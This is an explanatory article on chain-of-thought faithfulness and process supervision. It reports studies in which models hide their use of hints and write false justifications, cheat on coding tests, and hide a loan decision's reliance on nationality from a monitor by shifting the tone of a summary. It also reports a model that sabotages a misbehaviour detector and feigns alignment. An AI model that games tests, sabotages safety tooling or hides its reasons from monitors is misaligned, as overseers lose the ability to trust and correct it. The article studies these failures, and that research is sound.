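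The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy grew along the trace. A value near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as quickly as the model arrived at it. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so a good deal of its reasoning was performative even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

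Even when an answer is available early, the model may use the text that follows to check that first guess. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change of belief, so at least these passages seem to reflect real changes in what the model believes.

The problem gets worse as models get larger, if the questions stay the same. In the R1 family, a probe could predict larger models' MMLU answers more accurately at the beginning of the trace. In 2023, Anthropic's *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reported that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied. A process reward may therefore influence a model's answers while a task is difficult for it, but lose that influence as the task becomes easy.

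### Planted hints

Cutting a trace short shows whether the answer depends on it, but not what else could have produced the answer. In a well-known 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic deliberately introduced another cause by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or a line of false metadata containing the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged using it in the trace, and counted how often this happened.

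Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left it out were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity wasn't the reason. Training Claude with outcome reward on hard mathematics and coding problems raised this rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In a further test, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they admitted following the hints less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer. A process reward that checked the argument might have caught this, since an argument for a false conclusion must contain an error. It would be less likely to catch a model following a correct hint, because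 the model could write a sound derivation that had nothing to do with its choice.

Newer measurements are more encouraging, but they also depend heavily on the method. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026, on 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to decide whether the model had acknowledged the hint in its trace. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged each trace by looking for signs that the answer depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed only the remaining traces to a panel of language models. The table gives the percentage of traces that each method counted as acknowledging the hint for six of the models.

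| Model | Phrases, then panel | Single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. R1's 74.8% from the single judge is nearly double its 2025 figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, the judge was more generous, and the model may have been updated. The low 2025 figures are therefore not a fixed property of reasoning models, or even of R1.

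The type of hint made a large difference too. By the single judge's count, models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. An acknowledgement in the trace may not reach the user. A rough keyword count found one in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final responses.

### True text and used text

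Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and counted pairs where a model tended to give the same answer to both. In one pair about the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes to one version 25 times out of 25 and to the other 23 times out of 25, changing the date it gave for one of the films to fit each answer. Depending on the model, between 3% and 19% of pairs met the researchers' criteria for this inconsistency.

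The model may have been biased towards answering yes and then invented a date to justify that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began. But they say they haven't settled the direction of causation. The wording of the question might instead affect which date the model recalls, and that date might then determine the answer. In that case the model would be using its trace to reach the answer, but the trace would be wrong.

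Whether a trace is true and whether the model uses it are separate matters, and all four combinations can occur:

| | The text produces the answer | Something else produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The text is true** | a correct calculation that the model relies on | a sound derivation written to justify a correct hint |
| **The text is false** | a misremembered date that decides the comparison | a date invented to fit an answer already chosen |

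A verifier that checks claims against the evidence can show whether the written reasoning is grounded, but not whether it produces the answer. Measures like causal importance can show whether the answer depends on the reasoning, but not whether the evidence supports that reasoning, so neither method can replace the other.

### How much of the reasoning has to be visible

A trace can be useful without being a full record of how the model reached its answer. The evaluation group METR argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which treats the trace as a scratchpad that models use when they need one. METR repeated Anthropic's hint experiment with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, and added more complicated hints. One hint gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

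Some of these clues were so complicated that the models couldn't work them out without writing out the steps. Among 21,272 traces involving such clues, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, because a model that attributes the calculation to a dream still passes if it writes out the calculation. A second language model, which saw the trace but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those where it hadn't.

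There is good reason to expect the written reasoning to produce the answer when a problem requires a long chain of reasoning. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), language models with the standard design have to write out such chains because the text serves as their working memory. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their own questions weren't hard enough to require this.

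METR's result is good news for people who read traces to catch misbehaviour, but it applies less well to process rewards. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models follow the clues, which may have made them more open about doing so. Nobody had trained the models to get past the second model, whereas a process reward would put pressure on them to do that. The benefit also depends on models needing to write out their reasoning. Recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as discussed in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

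A trace that fully determines the answer can still contain bad reasons. Suppose a model writes "the handle is red, and tools with red handles are hammers" and then bases its answer on that text. The trace has high causal importance, and another model could easily recover the answer from it, but the first model will do no better than policy A in the new workshop.

A harder case is a model that writes "it has a claw" whenever it detects red, then bases its answer on that sentence. Unlike with policy C, cutting the trace short or deleting the mention of the claw would change the answer. The claim about the claw is also always true in training, so the trace passes both kinds of check. But the answer still depends on colour, because colour determines what the model writes. To discover this, the developer has to change the picture as well as the text, by repainting the handle and seeing whether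 the claw disappears from the trace. The evidence-dependence reward for image models also changes the picture, but it hides the whole tool, so it would miss this too.

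## Correct labels with the wrong reasons behind them

A developer may need to look at a model's reasons even if they can recognise every bad answer and never reward one. Most of the failures described so far depended on a weakness in the answer check, such as a verifier that accepted a list of trains as a rule, or in the training questions, such as a set where every hammer happened to have a red handle. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to remove both weaknesses. They trained a model only on honest answers, and it cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind.

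### Honest answers that taught cheating

The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had to write short computer functions. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the function had to return the smallest of three integers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct function fails that test, so the model could pass it only by writing an exception for those inputs, which the researchers counted as cheating.

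They prepared the training data in three steps:

1. They told GPT-4o-mini, in a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the user's message), to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It then cheated in 28% of its responses.
2. They sampled ten responses to each problem and kept one that didn't cheat. A language model did the first check. The researchers then read many of the responses themselves and removed two or three cheats it had missed, which left 146 examples.
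3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt removed, so that each looked like a response to an ordinary request.

On new problems, the resulting model cheated significantly more often than the baseline. When the system prompt stayed in place during fine-tuning, the model cheated less, as expected from training on honest answers.

Azarbal and colleagues suggest this happened because the reasoning traces dwelt on cheating, even though the answers were honest. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. In the problem about the smallest integer, the trace describes a way around the faulty test, followed by a decision to start with the correct logic. In another, about the largest of three integers, the trace contains a plan to return the first number in some cases to satisfy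 the tests, but the code returns the largest. Fine-tuning makes all of this text more likely, along with the correct code.

Training on honest examples could increase cheating by making a model consider it more often. As an invented example, suppose a model considers cheating in 10% of its traces and cheats in half of those, or 5% of all traces. After training on traces that consider cheating but end honestly, it might consider cheating in 40% of traces and cheat in 30% of those, or 12% of all traces. A model that already considers cheating in most of its traces can't consider it much more often, so the same training should reduce its cheating.

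The results with other models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses, without the system prompt, made GPT-4o cheat more, though it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheat less. But every model cheated more after training without the system prompt than after training with it.

### Other explanations

The main rival explanation is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that shows no visible sign of it. This usually requires the two models to share a starting point. The effect also appeared in models other than GPT-4o-mini, so Azarbal and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning can't fully explain it. Subliminal learning may still contribute, because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

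Some cheating responses might also have slipped through the filter. But the researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model chose between an honest function and one with a special case, so no judge was needed to identify cheating.

A more direct test would train on the code alone, without the traces. If cheating still rose, the written reasoning couldn't be responsible. Azarbal and colleagues agreed in the discussion under their post that this would be valuable, but their published experiment doesn't include it.

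They conclude that developers "might also need to reinforce the right reasons". Commenting on the result, Turner goes further and argues that training reinforces the computations that led to a rewarded answer as well as the answer. A reader objected that the experiment supports a narrower claim. Training on a trace makes its words more likely, but the model may produce those words through a different internal computation. The experiment is therefore about written reasons and has little bearing on policy C, whose written reasons are faultless.

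The thoughts about cheating also don't really count as reasons for the honest answers. The model considered cheating and then did something else, so these thoughts often didn't influence the code. They caused harm later, when the model wrote similar thoughts and acted on them.

A crude penalty on such sentences would discourage the model from mentioning that a test is wrong, which a user would want to know. It could also teach the model to cheat without writing about it, which is why Azarbal and colleagues are wary of training against a monitor that reads traces.

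Reasons can still matter when the labels are perfect, but the experiment doesn't show that perfect labels usually fail, and they worked when the prompt stayed the same. The researchers tested one kind of coding task and say that the mechanism they studied is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model think more about cheating could have a similar effect, however accurate the labels.

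### Judges that pick the right winner

Few tasks have labels this clean. For an advertisement or a short story, developers often use a reward model trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses. Training another model on its scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing the better response, so researchers can ask whether a correct choice has good reasons behind it.

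A judge that chooses between only two responses can easily be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that often chose the response people preferred but gave flawed criticisms of the two. This mismatch was very rare on mathematics problems, which have many more possible answers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind PRIME, measured this mismatch in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They started from a dataset in which experts had compared two responses and explained their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points backed by evidence, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven points. The tested model listed five reasons and gave its verdict, and another language model then compared those reasons with the expert's.

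Rationale consistency is the average share of the expert's points that the tested model also found:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{H_k}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases and $H_k$ is the number of expert points in case $k$. The score $s_{ij}$, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model's reason $j$ matches the expert's point $i$. The matching $\pi$ pairs points with reasons, using each point and each reason at most once so that one vague reason can't match several points.

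In one case, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert prefers response B and makes four points: response A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, while B fails to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chooses B, but because B carries the label "Under 100 Characters", uses emoji and separates its options clearly. It matches none of the expert's points and scores 0, while the larger o3 matches three of the four and scores 75%. B's label is accurate, but o3-mini would presumably have counted a false label in B's favour just as much.

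Among 19 models, o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in the same way. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

The measure seems fairly stable. Replacing the model that matches the reasons hardly changed the scores, and the models ranked similarly on a separate set of 207 creative-writing cases with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). But it measures agreement with an expert, so a judge gets no credit for finding a real flaw the expert missed. It also doesn't show that the listed reasons produced the verdict.

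Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with poor reasons "deceptive alignment". The name is misleading because the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues uses it for a model that pursues the training objective only to avoid being modified. Nothing in o3-mini's praise for emoji suggests such a strategy.

### Training judges on their reasons

The researchers then trained two judges by reinforcement learning, using this reward:

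$$R = R_{\text{verdict}}\times\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\,m_k$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is the number of expert points. For the judge's $k$-th reason, $m_k$ is 1 if it matches an expert point and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the expert made four points. A judge that matches three of them with its first, second and fourth reasons earns (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.69. If its third, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it earns about 0.36.

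A correct verdict with no matching reasons gets no reward, much as in PRIME. But an irrelevant reason at the end of the list doesn't lower the reward, and training didn't limit the list's length, so a judge could add extra reasons on the chance that another one matches. This resembles the padding that Arunkumar and colleagues found in explanations of access rules.

Rewarding the reasons alone failed in a different way, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

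The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts from judges trained with the combined reward and from judges trained only on their verdicts. RM-Bench tests, among other things, whether style sways a judge. JudgeBench has difficult knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Judge | RM-Bench, verdict only | RM-Bench, verdict and reasons | JudgeBench, verdict only | JudgeBench, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
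| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

This experiment is unusually close to the comparison between policies A and B. The two versions differed only in the reward used to train them, and the charts show that they earned almost identical verdict rewards during training. But they performed differently on unfamiliar tests, including one that tests for a likely shortcut, preferring a polished style.

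Before training, 17.76% of the judge's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. Training on verdicts alone raised that share to 61.97%, while training with the combined reward lowered it to 0.05%. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful checking earned little extra reward when only the verdict counted, so the judge relied on easier cues instead.

| Rationale consistency | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
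|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data as in training | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |

On creative writing, the combined reward mostly prevented a decline and added little to what the judge could already do.

The expert's points contain far more information than a single preference label, so the judges may have improved because they had more to learn from. Rewarding a third version for matching points from the wrong cases would test this, as irrelevant regions did for image models.

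### What the judge passes on

As with the step graders in mathematics, a reward model's mistakes matter most when another model trains on its scores. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a language model with each version of the larger judge and compared the resulting models on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult requests and creative-writing tasks.

| Model | Hard requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
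| Before reinforcement learning | 12.61 | 41.12 |
| Trained with the verdict-only judge | 19.10 | 62.00 |
| Trained with the judge of verdict and reasons | 21.22 | 69.08 |

The seven-point lead in creative writing is well outside the margins of error, but the margins for the hard requests overlap. The researchers attribute the lead to conditions that creative prompts often contain, such as a word limit or a required element, which an o3-mini-type judge doesn't check. The model being trained did better here because its judge had been rewarded for its reasons, although the model itself never was.

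### Cheating with permission

A model can also do the same thing for what amounts to a different reason, depending on what its instructions allow. In November 2025 Anthropic published *From shortcuts to sabotage*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it for help with code for their safety study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour.

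The researchers then changed the prompt's wording about cheating during training. When the prompt presented cheating as allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but its other bad behaviour fell sharply. Strict warnings against cheating made the other bad behaviour worse. Anthropic's theory is that a model which cheats with permission doesn't learn to associate cheating with wider misconduct.

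Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) reproduced the effect with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by copying the expected outputs. In one prompt, they told the model that cheating was "considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such prompts cheated. But on tests of misaligned behaviour, which included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague, they scored much like models that had never learned to cheat. Models that cheated without permission scored worse.

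The effect doesn't always appear. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect and that it is hard to predict which prompts will work.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same view of cheating before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents in which cheating helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of cheating, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating responses. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models trained without these documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the others.

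Some of that misalignment existed before the reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail test, but the difference remains when the researchers exclude that test. They suspect the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misconduct instead of breaking it. So a model's stated opinion of an act was a poor predictor of what it would learn from performing it.

### Three meanings of "reason"

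| Study | What counts as a reason | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues | words in the trace | whether the prompt that encouraged cheating stayed in training | more cheating without it |
| Wang and colleagues | the points a judge lists for its verdict | whether the reward depended on those points | better verdicts on new tests, and better creative writing from a model trained on them |
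| Anthropic | the context that permits or forbids an act | whether the prompt allowed cheating | less misconduct of other kinds when allowed |

The two coding experiments are more alike than these definitions suggest, because in both the model seems to have carried over into new situations whatever its training prompt didn't explain. When Azarbal and colleagues removed a prompt that explained the talk of cheating, the model began to cheat more under ordinary prompts. When Anthropic added a prompt that explained the cheating, the misconduct spread less. The traces alone can't account for Azarbal and colleagues' result, since honest responses written under the same prompt reduced cheating when that prompt was kept.

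Only Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons, so only their experiment directly supports doing so. A reward for grounded reasoning might not have helped in the other two experiments. GPT-4o-mini was often right when it wrote that a test was wrong, and a verifier comparing the trace with the problem would have approved. Checking a trace against the evidence also wouldn't show whether the developer had allowed cheating, because "exit before the tests run" describes the code equally well either way.

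## Process supervision and the problem of specifying what we want

Whether an act is acceptable depends on what the developer wants, which is hard to write down. Some AI safety researchers became interested in supervising reasoning because of this difficulty. They hoped people could judge the steps of a task even when they couldn't define a good result or would have to wait decades to see one.

### Ought's proposal

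In 2022 Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. It argues for process supervision and places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end are systems that developers optimise as a whole for their final results. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a part that looks like a model of the game. But training adjusted all the parts together to produce good results, so nothing guarantees that this part represents the game in a way people would recognise.

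At the other end, people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system supervised this way might clarify the question, search for studies, check how each one was designed, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. People would trust the answer because they trust the method, much as engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan for deploying it.

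Many systems combine outcome and process supervision. An AI business adviser could learn from the profits its decisions bring, or it could imitate decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor beforehand. A mixed version would use predicted profits only to choose among decisions that the supervisor already likes. Argos and VERITAS are mixed in a similar way, since both still reward correct answers.

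One of Stuhlmüller and Byun's two main reasons for preferring to supervise the process is that some outcomes arrive too late to train on. Nobody can wait thirty years to learn whether a forecast about a vaccine or a policy was right and then adjust the model that made it.

Another argument for process supervision is that capable systems will game outcome measures. Developers can't specify an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward some measure of whether things seem good. If the easiest way to raise that measure is to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution, a sufficiently capable system will eventually do so. Supervising only the process avoids this problem because training doesn't use an outcome measure.

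The argument about late outcomes describes the problem convincingly, but its solution is less convincing. People know which features make a medical study trustworthy largely because they have seen which kinds of study later proved wrong. Far fewer thirty-year forecasts have been checked against what happened, so it is harder to know which steps to reward.

The argument about gaming works only if developers don't train on outcomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that optimising the whole system would almost always improve any single measure. A reader replying to their post asks why the people running a system would resist the pressure to optimise it that way.

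Another reader doubts that process-based systems are easier to understand once they become complex. If this reader knew what outcome a system was optimised for and in what environment, they would expect to predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. If so, human effort might be better spent on specifying the outcome.

Two earlier experiments support this objection. Renaming the trains in the logic puzzles and moving the lowest point in pairs of grid pictures each removed a shortcut by improving the test of the answer, without requiring anyone to judge the reasoning. But in both cases a program could produce new versions of the problem and mark them exactly, which isn't possible for a thirty-year forecast.

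### Which parts make it safer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked which parts of process supervision would actually make an AI safer. He analysed a version favoured by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI. In Byrnes's example, an AI has to design a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. It works in a cycle:

1. The AI thinks for a while, cut off from people and from the live internet.
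2. It proposes a step, such as sending an email.
3. In a small share of cases, auditors stop it there and judge the proposal before anyone carries it out.
4. Training uses their judgement to adjust only the thinking done since the previous step.
5. In the other cases, the step goes ahead and the AI starts thinking again.

Byrnes bases the safety case on isolating the AI while it thinks and never training it on the consequences of its real actions, rather than on the readability of its proposals. The list of proposals doesn't show how the AI works, because each one is the outcome of thinking that nobody has seen. The AI could think for five hours in a way no human can follow, and the scheme would still work as designed.

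Suppose an agent raising money for a charity slightly misleads a donor in an email. Nobody notices and the donation arrives, so training on the amount raised makes misleading emails more likely. Over many rounds, the agent may become bolder and better at hiding what it does. Under the audited scheme, the donation has no effect on training, and a misleading email earns reward only if an auditor approves of it before it is sent.

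Byrnes accepts that this would largely solve the problem of accidentally rewarding dangerous acts. But it would still reward proposals that look better than they are, and it would teach the AI to persuade its auditors. He considers that much less dangerous than teaching it to gain power in the outside world.

However, he thinks the scheme does little to control which goals the AI learns. Auditors judge a proposal partly by its likely consequences, so an AI that cares about those consequences will often score well. It could learn long-term goals that match the auditors' wishes in every audited case but differ from them in an unfamiliar situation. Karnofsky thinks this is noticeably less likely than problems from rewarding unintended results, so he expects more from the scheme than Byrnes does.

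Byrnes is more confident that the scheme would be expensive, because good auditing might mean redoing much of the project. Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory tempers steel at. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't distinguish it from a thousand similar ones. Or suppose the AI asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure about a rule. The purchase is useful only if the AI really is unsure, and the auditor can't see whether it is.

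This estimate depends on Byrnes's expectation that advanced AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, using a learned model of the world. He says his conclusions may not apply to systems built more like today's language models.

### MONA: rewarding each step by its prospects

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a closely related method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action at step $i$ according to its immediate reward and everything expected to follow:

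$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\right]$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the task's prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer when the agent takes it. Earlier steps are not rewarded or penalised for later results.

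In the two language model experiments, the researchers gave ordinary reinforcement learning the same step-by-step rewards as MONA. The comparison therefore shows what can happen when developers reward the process but also let later results influence earlier steps.

**Writing tests and code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a small programming problem, then a function to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. The score for the function depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. (The researchers prompted the model to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it was already too good at these problems to improve.)

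After ordinary training, the agent earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorts. It earned less reward in training but did better on the separate tests, a pattern the researchers found over ten runs of each method.

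A simplified calculation shows why. The test score has a weight of 0.1. Suppose both thorough and trivial tests get full marks for correctness, and the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring penalties for length and format, the two methods give the test-writing step the following credit:

| Tests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
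| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

MONA removes the advantage of trivial tests, but in this example it rewards trivial and thorough tests equally, so the model's existing habits determine which kind it writes. An overseer who cared about coverage would reward thorough tests more.

**Deciding on loans.** The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised references to nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and cash flow predicted the correct decision only 70% of the time. The agent received +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if it ignored nationality.

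The MONA agent reached roughly that limit, and the ordinary agent went well above it while almost never triggering the monitor. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, but the MONA agent's hardly changed.

The ordinary agent had hidden the influence of nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent's summary stressed that the loan was small and teaching a stable profession. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the summary stressed her low disposable income instead. Both summaries quoted her income and expenses correctly, so a verifier checking those figures against the application would have found no error. Changing the nationality exposed the agent's real reason, as repainting the handle would for policy C.

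In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so the monitor may not have taught the agent to hide its reasons.

In a game on a small grid, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera points at the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect two rewards. The agent gains 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move, so cheating in 20 moves would earn 1.80 points, compared with 0.92 for doing the task properly in 8.

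The researchers created the overseer's approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. With perfect approval of this kind, agents trained with MONA avoided the cheat. An agent that always cheated at the start of training also unlearned the cheat, so MONA must do more than keep agents from discovering bad strategies. Cheating became more common when the researchers made training take more future steps into account.

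Real overseers don't have a perfect policy to consult. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer with two small learned models. One estimated how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to belong to the cheat. The reward was the difference between the two estimates. The table compares Heath's best learned-overseer run with results from the data Farquhar and colleagues released.

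| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer seems to have prevented cheating, but the agent rarely completed the task, so it had little chance to cheat. Heath also trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Longer training might have improved the agent or brought the cheating back.

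### What MONA gives up

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had an untrained copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as the overseer's approval. The agent soon learned to influence the copy's decisions through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the loans again. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step seems good in advance, rather than on its results.

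This also means overseers' mistakes can persist. If overseers wrongly believe that a method works, MONA will keep rewarding it, however bad the results are. MONA will also discourage good ideas that overseers don't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move.

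MONA can provably find the best possible policy if the overseer has ideal foresight. If the approval reflects how well a human expert would do from each new position, perfect optimisation produces a policy at least as good as the expert's. MONA can therefore do better than imitation, but the overseer's foresight limits how much better. The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, because it would probably reduce performance and developers can still catch most misbehaviour in other ways.

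MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding experiment, an agent could still write a function that recognises each test and returns the expected output. A model trained with Argos gives one response and gets one reward, so its whole response is a single step and MONA would change nothing. MONA could change how search agents are trained, because their final answers affect how training rewards their earlier queries.

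### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In all three MONA experiments, the reward reinforced behaviour the researchers didn't want, which is an outer alignment problem. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to reach it reliably, but when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

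The agent was still competent, since it avoided the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment but still looks like it is skilfully pursuing some goal. By contrast, an agent that exploits a badly specified reward keeps earning a high reward. The ordinary loan agent got a high reward for decisions the researchers considered unfair, while the CoinRun agent missed a correctly specified reward.

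Counting the coins an agent collects can hide the failure, because the coin is often on the agent's route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent's small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward and the training levels aren't enough to determine exactly which goal an agent has learned, so they may not be enough to predict how it will fail. Langosco and colleagues' agent has one part that chooses moves and another that estimates how promising a situation is. The estimating part gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The two parts had learned different wrong goals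 from the same reward.

The intended goal can be unclear too. In a maze experiment, the same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which they had not needed to decide for the training mazes.

### What a reasoning check could have added

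Suppose the CoinRun agent, which produces no text, also wrote down what it was trying to reach. An agent that ran to the end of the level and gave that as its goal would be like policy A in the hammer example, while one that went to the coin and said so would be like policy B. A verifier designed to treat the coin as the goal could favour the second agent when the two otherwise score the same.

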